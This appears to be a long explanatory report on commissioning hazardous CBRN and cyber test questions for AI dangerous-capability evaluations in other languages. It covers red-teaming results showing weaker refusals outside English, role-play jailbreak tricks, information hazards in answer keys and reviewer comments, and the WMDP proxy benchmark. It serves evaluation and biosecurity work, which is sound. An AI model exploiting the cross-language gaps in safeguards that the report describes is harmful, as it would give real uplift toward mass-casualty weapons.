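# Information hazards and expert vetting when hazardous AI test questions are commissioned in other languages

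## Why hazardous test questions are wanted in languages other than English

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can materially help someone cause serious harm, such as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction or a major cyberattack. Developers of the most capable models run these tests before a release, chiefly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and on cyber operations, and cite the results in claims about a model's risk. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, describes them as a key part of the companies' own safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

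Most hazardous test questions for AI models are in English. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier AI models, describes this problem in its July 2026 issue brief, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*. Testing a model properly in Korean or Arabic requires finding specialists who speak the language and paying them to write questions that may themselves be dangerous to keep.

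### What an item is, and who orders it

Each question in such a test, together with its answer key and marking guide, is called an item, and the specialist who drafts or reviews it is the item writer. Formats vary widely. SecureBio, a non-profit that writes biology tests and runs them on laboratories' unreleased models, uses both questions where the model must pick every correct option and open questions that graders mark against a rubric. The rubric for World Class Bio, SecureBio's set of 96 questions on very rare expert knowledge, lists points that an answer must contain and points that it must not.

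A test question about baking might ask for the most likely cause of a gummy crumb in a rye loaf that had its full time in an oven at the right temperature. The answer key would say that the dough was not sour enough, so enzymes in the flour broke down the starch. The marking guide would give credit for naming the acidity or the enzymes, but not for blaming too little kneading, since rye gets little of its structure from gluten. Only someone who has baked rye could write that rule about kneading, and even a baker with thirty years of experience might not be able to write it in Turkish.

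Items that test whether a model refuses have extra parts. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean-language commission of 1,235 tasks by Scale AI, a data contractor, and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Of these tasks, 389 concern CBRN weapons and explosives. Each task pairs a harmful request with a harmless one that uses similar words, which helps identify models that refuse anything containing an alarming keyword. Each task also has its own set of one to seven yes-or-no marking criteria.

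Laboratories, government institutes, non-profits and contractors all commission test questions, often jointly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Anthropic's biology tests include virology tasks the company developed with SecureBio and two contractors, Deloitte and Signature Science, as well as material from FutureHouse and Faculty.ai. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the developers of an open model in Switzerland checked its behaviour by hand in five languages, including Serbian, and gave the government's Spiez Lab early access for CBRN and explosives testing. The organisations that pay for, write and run a question may therefore be different, and may be in different countries.

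### Safeguards that may be weaker in another language

One reason to test outside English is that a model's safeguards may not hold there. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs. Both safeguards depend on examples, which have been mostly in English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that English was studied almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Of 20 leading models whose reports showed support for many languages, only 5 came with a description of safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) in several languages.

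Small open models do show the expected weakness in languages other than English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with harmful requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 requests in English, and 35 to 375 requests in the other five languages combined. With only 75 requests, the true rate of unsafe replies in English could still be about 4%. The count excludes requests for song lyrics because the model cannot write fluent Yoruba lyrics, and its failure to produce them would have been mistaken for caution.

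Results are less consistent across more models. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives figures for eight open models. Harmful requests succeeded against Olmo-32B 4.1% of the time in English and 17.6% in Albanian, but against Llama-70B 11.9% of the time in English and 1.7% in Czech. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 of them failed most often in English. But many configurations are the same model at different sampling settings, and 16 of the 22 belong to a single family, xAI's Grok. On a second set of prompts, though, 22 of 53 configurations failed most often in English, this time including eight from the GPT family.

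The strongest recent models may have closed the safety gap between English and other languages for ordinary harms. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both had a perfect safety score of 1.00 in English and across a four-language sample. Twelve weaker or older models scored an average of 0.03 lower across the four languages than in English. English prompts make up a quarter of that sample, so the gap between English and the other three languages is about 0.04.

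Very little of this concerns CBRN. The joint tests by national AI institutes in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covered ten languages and five harm categories, none of them CBRN. The Korean project is the exception, and its result was unexpected. On a 100-point harm scale, models scored about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and 7.9 points lower on the CBRN and explosives tasks. When Lee and colleagues removed the role-play and other tricks surrounding the requests, closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 percentage points, but the five open models complied more often, by 6.0. The researchers explain the open models' result by saying that red-teamers had refined the tricks on US-centred models and that the tricks became less effective in translation.

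If that is right, translating an attack weakens it, and a reassuring score in Korean may reflect the translation as much as the model. These results support the claim that an English score is a poor guide to the score in another language, at least for open models, and that nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low without running the test. They are not strong enough to support the claim that safety is worse outside English.

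The evaluator is testing the safeguards here, so has to leave them on. The Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear whether failures outside English come from the model, the classifiers around it, or both, and recommends testing the bare model and the deployed product separately. A developer who sees only that the product gave a bad answer in Swahili does not know whether to repair the model or the classifiers.

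### Knowledge that an English test may miss

The other reason, unrelated to refusals, is that some technical knowledge is found in journals, manuals and professional communities that do not use English, and developers may have trained a model on that material. An assessment in English alone may then understate what the model can supply.

The best measurements of how much science is published outside English come from biodiversity conservation, a harmless field. Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland (2016), in *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science*, searched Google Scholar in 16 languages for conservation documents from 2014. Of 75,513 results, 35.6% were not in English, and about half of the Spanish ones sampled had neither a title nor an abstract in English, so an English search would not find them. They also describe a case closer to the present subject, in which the World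 Health Organization at first missed reports that pigs in China had caught avian influenza because the papers were in Chinese-language journals. A larger screening from 2021, *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity*, found 1,234 relevant studies in other languages, compared with 4,412 in English, though the non-English studies tended to have less robust designs. Neither count covers virology or chemistry, where the non-English share could well be lower because conservation depends heavily on local knowledge.

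Models often can't use in one language a fact they know in another, so an evaluator who asks about a Chinese finding in English may miss knowledge that the model would show in Chinese. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tested this transfer with facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. For example, Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films, has an article only in the German Wikipedia among those 12. The paper measured how many of the facts that a model got right in the source language it also got right in another. The best scores were 67.0% for GPT-4o and 65.0% for Gemini 2.0 Pro, so roughly a third of the facts failed to transfer. Gemini 2.0 Pro's scores ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian), and transfer was much better between languages that share a script.

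Those models are old, and newer ones may do better, but size alone does not seem to solve the problem. Within one model series, Goldman and colleagues found that transfer levelled off at around 14 billion parameters. More recently, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed the Persian text about certain subjects from a model's training data, left the English text in, and tested the model on those subjects in Persian. The model scored 39.9%, where the paper counts any score above 26.0% as evidence of transfer. The experiment measured transfer from English into another language, while the worry about hidden capabilities concerns transfer in the other direction, so the result supports the general pattern more than that specific worry.

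Here the test is meant to measure the underlying model, and safeguards interfere with that. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the filters on biological content were off, but the model's trained refusals remained. It declined so often on one set of protein-design tasks that the testers could conclude little about its ability. A cleaner method is to test a "helpful-only" model, which, as SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains, has neither outer guardrails nor learned refusals.

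The two reasons also call for different items. A good translation of an English question can check, with some loss, whether a refusal holds in Thai. It cannot test for knowledge that exists only in Thai, because whoever wrote the English original did not have that knowledge. That requires native authoring, in which fluent specialists write the items in the target language from the start.

### The Forum's brief and the four routes

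The Frontier Model Forum says that CBRN and cyber evaluations should measure uplift, meaning how much further a person gets with the model than with their other available resources. Laboratories use the same idea in their own rules. For example, Amazon's CBRN threshold requires "material uplift beyond what is available through public tools or research" (*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, 2026).

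The direct way to measure uplift is a trial with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by Anthropic, in which groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days for a planning task. One group had basic internet resources, another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and Deloitte graded the results. Written test questions cost less but measure uplift less directly. Language complicates both methods. A web search in Thai may turn up less than one in English, so the same answer from a model would give more uplift to someone who reads only Thai. The Forum therefore wants baselines for each language, built on searches in that language.

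On staffing, the brief is blunt. Each language needs people with deep expertise in the risk domain and native fluency, and fluency alone will not do. The Forum gives no count of such people and no costs, and its members are the companies that would be paying for many of these commissions, so its remarks on scarcity are better evidence of how the industry sees the problem than of how large the problem is. It also observes that suitable test material outside English is scarce, which forces evaluators to trade off four routes against one another. The brief leaves the terms undefined, but in ordinary use they come to this:

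- Synthetic generation: a language model drafts the items, with or without human checking.
- Translation: a person or a program renders existing items, usually English ones, in the target language.
- Native collection: evaluators gather questions or other material that speakers of the language have already produced, and turn it into items.
- Expert authoring: a specialist in the subject writes new items from scratch, and where that specialist also works in the target language from the start, this is native authoring.

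Real projects mix these approaches. For the Korean commission, in-house red-teamers wrote 496 new pairs of prompts, and the team took another 739 from an earlier English set. Native Korean speakers then translated all of them and replaced American places and institutions with Korean ones, a practice known as transcreation. Lee and colleagues describe these translators as skilled in translation and cultural adaptation, with degrees in business, science and engineering, law or linguistics, but do not mention CBRN expertise. So even in this project, the knowledge of attacks and the knowledge of Korean came from separate groups.

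### The steps of a commission

A full commission by native authoring would go through nine steps, roughly in this order, although drafting and review tend to loop.

1. Scope: the commissioner chooses the threats and the languages, and decides what nobody may write down even for a test.
2. Recruit: it looks for people who combine the subject with native fluency.
3. Vet: it checks each candidate's identity, expertise, background and conflicts of interest before showing them any items.
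4. Clear legally: lawyers work out whether export-control or secrecy law limits who may write or read the questions.
5. Draft: item writers produce the question, the answer key and the marking guide.
6. Review: other specialists check the facts and the language, and ask whether the item gives too much away.
7. Store: the commissioner keeps the items private, so that outsiders cannot read them and developers cannot train models on them.
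8. Run: evaluators put the items to the model, with safeguards on or off depending on what they want to learn, and grade the answers in the language of the test.
9. Retire: they withdraw items that have leaked or gone stale and order new ones, which in most cases means going back to the specialists.

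## How a test question can itself give dangerous help

Before ordering any questions, a commissioner has to decide what nobody may write down, even for a test. Later writers on biosecurity mostly take their terms for this problem from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The first draft of a question may contain mistakes that would mislead a thief as much as a model. Reviewers correct these mistakes, which makes the question a fairer test but also more dangerous if it leaks, because the information in it is now true.

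### The hazards that apply to a commission

Bostrom sorts hazards partly by the form in which information travels. Four of his six forms matter here:

- Data hazard: specific details create the risk, as with a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon.
- Idea hazard: a general idea creates the risk, because a well-prepared person can work out the details. Sometimes it is enough to learn that a thing is possible.
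- Attention hazard: pointing to a potent idea or fact creates the risk, even if the idea or fact is already public.
- Signalling hazard: an action gives away something about whoever took it.

Data hazards are the easiest to screen for, since a commissioner can ban certain kinds of detail, but attention hazards are harder. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker faces a long search for a good one, and a list of promising methods shortens that search. He adds that the better defenders focus on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy. Evaluators do much the same when they ask specialists which steps towards a weapon matter most and then commission questions about those steps.

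Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) give two historical cases in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. Japan concluded from the Geneva Protocol's public ban on biological weapons that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme. Both cases concern a whole class of weapon rather than a test question, so they show that attention can do harm but not how much harm a single question would add.

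Bostrom's example of a signalling hazard is a scholar who avoids a subject because it attracts cranks. A virologist invited to write questions about weapons might hesitate for a similar reason. The order can also reveal information, since a request for fifty chemistry questions in one language suggests that somebody suspects a model is weak in that language. Governments guard against this kind of leak. The Department of Justice's *National Security Classification And Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act*, a set of US training slides, covers the "Glomar" response, in which an agency refuses to say whether records exist because the answer alone would do harm.

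Lewis and colleagues doubt that anyone can sort biology into safe and dangerous knowledge, because so much of it can be used for both medicine and harm. They ask how much more harm someone could do with a piece of information than with what is already widely available. When an attacker needs several pieces, the hardest to find is the most hazardous. That piece may be tacit knowledge, practical know-how that specialists rarely write down.

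### What each part of a commission gives away

Suppose a bakery hires bakers to write questions that test whether a chatbot could help a rival copy its secret rye loaf. A rival who obtained the paperwork would learn something different from each part.

- The brief to writers: to get useful questions, the bakery has to name the stages it thinks are hardest to copy. The rival learns where to spend effort and what the bakery is afraid of, without seeing a single question.
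- The question: if it asks why the crumb turns gummy as the loaf cools, the rival learns that this problem exists and is worth solving. Any temperatures or quantities in the question are data as well.
- The answer key: this is the solution, and a specialist has checked it.
- The marking guide: it lists acceptable alternatives and tempting mistakes, so the rival gets several working methods and a list of dead ends. For someone who has already tried and failed, the dead ends may be worth more than the key.
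- Rejected drafts: reviewers throw out some questions because they reveal too much, so the reject pile may hold the worst material in the project. Questions rejected as too easy show which stages are no obstacle.
- Reviewers' comments: a remark such as "the textbooks recommend this, but it fails with fresh flour" is tacit knowledge, now in writing.
- The whole set: a good test covers every stage, and if the questions follow the order of baking, the set with its keys comes close to being the recipe.

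The brief and the comments probably get less care than they need because neither looks like test content. People send briefs to candidates who then turn the job down, and write comments in whatever document or email thread is open. A commissioner who secures only the finished items protects perhaps half of the hazardous material.

### Why a collection can be worse than its parts

A commissioner might hope to avoid these dangers by using only published facts. Officials who classify government secrets have long argued over whether that works. Quist (1991), a classification officer at the American nuclear site Oak Ridge, mostly thought in *Classification of Compilations of Information* that a collection of harmless facts stays harmless. He reasoned that if releasing each fact does no damage, releasing all of them does none either, and an adversary could gather them without help. If a collection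 does expose a secret, at least one of its parts should have been secret from the start, and the remedy is to find and protect that part.

But this argument covers only mechanical gathering that a clerk could do, such as listing the road distances between towns. According to Quist, a compiler who uses expertise to pick out the reliable facts, or who adds critical comments, contributes new information that may need protection in its own right. This applies to a test set, because its writers choose which of several published claims to trust and record their choice in the answer key.

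The adding-up argument also depends on who the adversary is. Quist tells classifiers to assume a reader who is highly qualified and knows all the related public material. A collection saves such a reader some time. It may help a novice more, because a novice may not know which facts to look for or may not recognise them on the page. Lewis and colleagues similarly argue that sharing an easily discovered hazard does little harm if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, but that if they are many and unskilled, publicising even an easy insight can help a good number of them past a step they would not have managed alone. Evaluators who worry about uplift to novices should therefore be more cautious about public facts than Quist was.

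Current American rules allow officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts. In an example from the Justice Department's slides, an intern compiles a report on terrorism from unclassified data, and his superiors start to see trends that would harm national security if the report became public. An earlier version of the rule, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, required the collection to reveal an "additional association or relationship" that the separate facts did not. A reviewer could apply the same standard to a set of test questions by asking whether reading them together shows a connection that no single question shows. The slides also describe a "mosaic", in which harmless-looking records complete a picture when someone combines them with public material, so the reviewer also has to consider other published benchmarks and papers.

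Even the order of a list can reveal sensitive information. Quist describes a 1978 court case over the titles of studies by the US National Security Council. Many of the titles were unclassified, but in date order they would have shown foreign analysts what had worried the government and when. The court let the Council withhold the list but left open a later claim to an edited version in scrambled order. Shuffling a test set and removing its topic labels would take almost no effort.

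Another partial remedy is to keep contributors from seeing one another's work. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, proposed a private database for screening DNA orders, to which each expert would add dangerous sequences without seeing what the others had added. Question writers could work the same way, but someone would still have to check the set for gaps and duplicates, and that person would see every question.

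### What another language adds

Lewis and colleagues count obscurity as a real but unreliable protection. Some readers can't follow professional jargon, and some won't see how a result could be misused unless the author spells it out. Language can also obscure information. Anyone who reads the language of a regional journal can learn a detail published there, but few others will find it, just as an English search would miss the Spanish conservation papers.

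Native authoring weakens this protection. A writer hired to find knowledge that an English test would miss will look for just such details, isolate the useful fact in a question, confirm it in the answer key and, quite possibly, supply an English version for the commissioner's staff. Machine translation had already made the journal readable, but a reader still had to know which article to translate.

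A test item that only repeats an English textbook may also, once translated into Thai, give readers information that is hard to find in that language. A commissioner could use the Frontier Model Forum's proposed baselines for each language to judge how much a leaked item would add.

But fewer people can make that judgement about questions in other languages. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, a working paper from RAND's Meselson Center, ask researchers how novel and how accessible their hazardous information is. A reviewer who cannot read the Thai literature cannot tell whether a Thai question repeats a textbook or reveals something obscure. In a small field, the only other qualified reader may be the writer's former student. The RAND guidance is also based on a literature search limited to English publications.

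Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a danger does more harm than overestimating it. Commissioners who follow that advice will reject more questions in languages with few reviewers, which will leave them with the fewest test questions in the languages they already know least about.

### The dispute over secrecy

Specialists disagree about how cautious to be. In *Anonymous answers*, a collection of interviews by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, eleven biosecurity experts explain how they handle hazardous information. Roughly four lean towards openness and four towards caution. The organisation chose people it considered trustworthy, so the interviews illustrate the arguments but are weak evidence of how common each view is.

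One argument for openness is that outsiders can't check what is kept secret. An expert in the collection complains that a few people have gained great influence by invoking information hazards, and that they are wrong too often, on subjects where outsiders can check them, to deserve that much trust. Similarly, if the answer key for a secret test question is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong and looks less dangerous than it is, and nobody outside the project can notice the error.

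Secrecy also makes findings harder to replicate. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. When other laboratories eventually examined the bacteria, their findings contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the secrecy had restricted work on treatments and made the risk harder to assess. Secrecy can also keep defenders from getting information they need. Another of the anonymous experts says that the US government gives the people who check DNA orders only some of the sequences it considers dangerous. The expert calls this probably the best argument against secrecy.

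One expert who favors caution is irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining how to misuse it. Writing test questions is uncomfortably close to this. Esvelt argues that each new citation of an already public hazard seems harmless, but that together the citations make dangerous details easy for anyone to find. He deliberately left the citations out of his own paragraph on the subject.

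The two sides disagree about the publicity given to the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, which a team published in 2018. Esvelt points out that specialists already knew such work was possible, and that the harm came from news coverage that explained the implications to everyone else. One of the anonymous experts, who had worked on the same case, decided to publicise the danger because governments were neglecting it. The expert argues that people with the skill to exploit such information already read the literature, and that those who learn of it from the news lack that skill.

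That defence is weaker if an AI model can supply the missing skill. Dangerous-capability evaluations exist because nobody is sure whether models can, so a commissioner deciding how to protect the test should not assume that they can't.

Much of the disagreement is about who should see the test items. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish note in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that telling a single key researcher can bring almost all the benefit of sharing some ideas. One of the anonymous experts asks whether sharing is needed to inspire action, whether the recipient has the power to act, and whether the recipient can be discreet. The arguments from scrutiny and replication support giving a larger number of qualified outsiders access to the test set, but not putting it on the internet, where developers could also train models on it. The evaluator can still publish how many items there are,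 who wrote them and how often reviewers disagreed. One of the openness camp's complaints remains, because somebody still chooses the outsiders.

The timing of a review matters because withdrawing a test question after a public row could be worse than leaving it alone. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression draws attention to the information it is meant to hide. He gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Both Esvelt and Lewis et al. want the review to happen before the work starts.

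### Deciding whether to write an item

The RAND working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, sets out a procedure for early review. A project leader answers 10 questions with the proposal, which takes less than half an hour. The leader answers 16 more within eight weeks of starting and no later than the project's midpoint. Everyone repeats both forms at the end, to catch hazards that nobody foresaw. The team scores likelihood and consequences from 1 to 5, and a grid converts the two scores into one of four recommendations: carry on as normal, publish without the hazardous details, share only with people who need to know, or do not do the research. For example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 lead to a recommendation to leave out the methods or sensitive data. Managers can call in independent reviewers but make the final decision themselves.

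Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the grid can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same box, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. This matters most for catastrophic but unlikely events. The grid also helps less with test items, because its two middle recommendations concern who may see the results. A commissioner who already plans to keep the items private has settled most of that, but still has to decide whether to write the item at all.

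A workable rule is to write an item only if what it adds to the measurement outweighs the help it would give an attacker, allowing for the chance that it leaks. The two sides have no common unit, so nobody can calculate the answer, but a commissioner can still compare candidate items by asking four questions:

1. Would any result on this item change a decision about the model? If not, there is no reason to write it.
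2. If the item leaked with its key and marking guide, how much further would it take someone who reads that language, beyond what they could already find? The reviewer should ask this of the item alone and again of the item with the rest of the set.
3. Would a less revealing item measure nearly as much? Dropping a quantity or the explanation from the key sometimes costs the test nothing.
4. Is the hazard likely to grow, for instance because a technique is getting cheaper? Lewis and colleagues advise judging the forecast as well as the present.

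Under this rule, a near-duplicate question has to be almost harmless to be worth writing, because it adds so little precision. If a model gets half of 100 similar, independent questions right, the standard error of its score is 5 percentage points. One more such question lowers that to about 4.98, and halving it to 2.5 would take 400 questions in all.

A test question on a stage of an attack that no other question covers adds the most to the measurement, but it may also supply the piece an attacker could not find. Evaluators can leave the gap and say so in their report, or they can ask about neighbouring knowledge that is safer to write down. The WMDP benchmark takes the second approach, sorting knowledge into levels of hazard and leaving out the most dangerous.

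## Proxy questions that avoid writing the dangerous knowledge down

A proxy question asks about less dangerous knowledge, in the hope that the score will track knowledge too dangerous to write down. The best-known public set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. At the time, AI companies' own tests of hazardous knowledge were private and covered only a few specific routes to an attack, so outside researchers had little to work with.

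Li and colleagues also wanted a public target for unlearning, altering a trained model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge. They therefore favoured questions about knowledge that mainly helps attackers, because a model that had unlearned the rules of laboratory safety would be less useful to honest scientists.

The paper has two versions, one with 4,157 questions and one with 3,668. The publicly released benchmark is the smaller set, but the validity check discussed below comes from the version with 4,157.

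### Three levels of knowledge, three kinds of proxy

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general knowledge, such as what mitochondria do or what ransomware is. The highest is the dangerous material itself, such as instructions for making a pathogen. The middle level is expert knowledge that leads towards the dangerous material, and all the WMDP questions come from it. If unlearning works as intended, removing the middle level also removes much of the highest and leaves the lowest intact.

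The middle level is large, so question writers need a way to choose from it. The paper uses three relations to the dangerous knowledge:

- Precursor: something a person has to know or do before they can reach the dangerous knowledge.
- Neighbour: something from the same topic that falls just on the safe side of the line. Li and colleagues use this for chemistry, where questions on a single topic can vary widely in hazard.
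- Component: one part of the dangerous whole. A cyberweapon, for example, needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread.

Take the bakery with the secret rye loaf again. It does not want to put the full schedule of times, temperatures and quantities in a test, so it could ask these questions instead:

- Precursor: why does rye dough need to be sour? Without enough acid, the crumb turns gummy.
- Neighbour: how does a wheat starter usually change if the baker keeps it cool and stiff instead of warm and wet? It tastes sharper, because it contains more acetic acid.
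- Component: what happens when a baker pours boiling water over part of the flour? The starch swells and holds water, so the bread stays moist for longer. The secret loaf includes this step, as many rye breads do.

Each of these questions can mislead the bakery. A chatbot that fails the precursor question would struggle to adjust the schedule to a different oven, but it could still recite a leaked recipe. The neighbour question works only if people learn about wheat starters and the secret loaf from the same sources. If the only record of the secret is a notebook in the bakery's safe, a model trained on every sourdough book will do well on the question but contain no information about the secret.

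A model can pass every component question and still be unable to combine the steps. Component questions also reveal part of the recipe, since a rival who reads this one learns that the loaf probably involves boiling water. The bakery can hide that by mixing in questions about steps from breads it doesn't make.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but they accept that a model with a high score may still be unable to put its knowledge together in the right sequence. The second point gets weaker as models get better at reasoning.

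### How the WMDP team screened its questions

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They began with threat models, which describe the stages of an attack, and asked what an attacker would need to know at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations then checked every question for quality.

The team screened for sensitive content separately. Specialists flagged any question they judged too sensitive, and the team dropped flagged questions at once. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two further experts decided whether each question in those subjects was sensitive. Outside lawyers also reviewed the benchmark against US export controls.

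If none of these roles overlap, a single biology question needs five specialists: one to write it, two to check its quality and two to check its sensitivity. That is feasible in English, but in a language with a handful of suitable virologists, the same people would have to fill several roles, and the checks would be less independent.

Screening also limits what the benchmark can measure. Li and colleagues left out some areas of biology because naming them in public could be harmful, and their questions on the release of pandemic agents cover only historical cases. These omissions are sensible, but they mean the benchmark cannot show how a model would do on the missing subjects, so unusual strength in one of them would go undetected.

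### The validity check and its limits

Li and colleagues tested the proxy with 122 biology questions that they had screened out as too sensitive to publish. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, answered these private questions about as accurately as the public ones. Zephyr scored 65.5% and Yi 76.3% on the public biology questions, where guessing would give 25%. Unlearning lowered these scores to 29.3% and 30.9%, and it also removed the knowledge behind the private questions.

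This is evidence that the proxy works, which few tests of hazardous knowledge have. But 122 questions are too few to show that scores on the public and private questions agree closely. If a model gets 70% of them right, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 122), or about 8 percentage points. With 50 questions, a more realistic number for a commission in a smaller language, it is about 13 points. The two scores could therefore truly differ by several points without anyone noticing.

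The formula also assumes that the 122 questions are a random sample of all the dangerous questions someone might ask, but they are not. Reviewers rejected them from a set that the writers intended to be publishable, so most are probably only slightly too sensitive. Similar scores on questions just above and just below the reviewers' cutoff are weak evidence about knowledge far above it.

A proxy that is always 20 points easier than the real test would still be useful, provided that everyone knew about the gap and it stayed the same from model to model, so equal accuracy isn't quite the right standard. Checking that the gap is constant takes many models of different kinds. Two aren't enough, especially when one is much larger and would be expected to do better on almost any test of knowledge.

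The unlearning experiment doesn't solve this problem, because the method left most of the models' other knowledge intact but removed more virology than it should have. On the introductory virology questions in MMLU, a general benchmark, Zephyr's score fell from 52.4% to 22.9% and Yi's from 56.6% to 27.7%, roughly what guessing would give. Scores on an ordinary university virology exam would therefore have fallen along with scores on the private questions. The experiment shows that the private questions depend on virology in general, but not that WMDP tracks them better than a harmless exam would.

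The check also covered only biology questions in English. The chemistry and cybersecurity questions have no equivalent check, so their validity depends on the judgement of the people who chose them.

Proxy questions are meant to avoid the need to write dangerous ones, but anyone repeating the check needs some dangerous questions to test the proxy against. Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points at 70% accuracy would take about 320 dangerous questions. Running more models on the same 50 questions helps less than it might seem, because a question that is easy for one model is usually easy for the others.

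### Quiz questions and practical questions

Another criticism is that WMDP tests the wrong kind of knowledge. Ho and Berg (2025), of the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* They think many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz, possibly because the benchmark was designed for unlearning, not to measure practical laboratory skill. They also find that a poor score on such tests is reassuring, but a good score is highly ambiguous. By June 2025 the leading models had nearly perfect scores on most public biology benchmarks, so those benchmarks could no longer provide reassurance about the models that mattered most.

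Ho and Berg prefer SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions describe a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong, often with an image, and ask what the problem is. SecureBio chose problems that often require tacit knowledge and whose answers are not on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. A similar question about baking would show a photograph of a sliced loaf with a dense line along the bottom and ask what the baker should change.

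Virologists routinely troubleshoot experiments in legitimate work, so a question like this can test a relevant skill without mentioning a weapon. The answer key can still be harmful, since Ho and Berg value the test because it covers know-how relevant to creating animal pathogens. Although the test looks more innocent than WMDP, a leaked copy might help an attacker more.

Ho and Berg are more critical of another practical benchmark, FutureHouse's LAB-Bench. One part of it inserts errors into published laboratory protocols and asks the model to find them. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble real ones, and they point out that an attacker could simply look up the correct protocol. Questions based on laboratory work therefore don't necessarily test practical ability.

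One reply to the complaint about quizzes is to use WMDP only as a first screen. Li and colleagues suggest that a score above some threshold should lead to a fuller evaluation by biosecurity experts. An ambiguous high score is acceptable here because nobody treats it as the final answer. The screen stops separating leading models once they all exceed the threshold, but it may still separate smaller models, or perhaps leading models tested in languages in which they perform less well.

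Li and colleagues also answer the objection that attackers are limited by materials and equipment rather than knowledge. They argue that laboratory automation and outsourcing may remove those obstacles, that some knowledge helps people get around them, and that knowing about more dangerous threats increases the expected harm even if the obstacles remain. These points support testing for knowledge in general, but they don't show that a multiple-choice quiz is a good way to do it.

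Written tests cannot measure some skills. Ho and Berg discuss "somatic" tacit knowledge, the physical skill people acquire by doing laboratory work, and the difficulty of getting access to a well-equipped laboratory. They think sceptics may overrate somatic knowledge, since virologists don't seem to consider it much more important than other obstacles. They conclude that the existing tests are not strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but that Anthropic was still largely justified in tightening its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because the tests could not rule out the danger.

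Ho and Berg were also wary of inferring uplift from multiple-choice scores. More recent evidence partly eases that concern. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology tasks that took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the benchmarks also had scores from experts using only the internet, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them.

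So a model's knowledge carries over to its user, at least for work at a computer. But the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so a model's own score can overstate how well a beginner would do with it. The study measured success with benchmark tasks, so it does not show whether the novices would have succeeded in a laboratory.

### Questions that could be innocent

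Another approach is to ask questions that both honest and dishonest people would ask. *Introducing DualChem*, by research lead Sehwag (2026), describes a benchmark of 600 such chemistry questions, which Scale AI released in October 2026. The questions cover areas such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. Chemists wrote them, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Scale developed the benchmark with a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and government specialists helped decide its scope.

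Scale tested about 30 leading models, which averaged around 50% accuracy. The best reached around 67%, so the benchmark still leaves room for higher scores, unlike most of the older biology benchmarks. In a separate trial, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one. Sehwag does not say in the announcement how many people took part, so it is hard to judge how precise the 16-point gain is.

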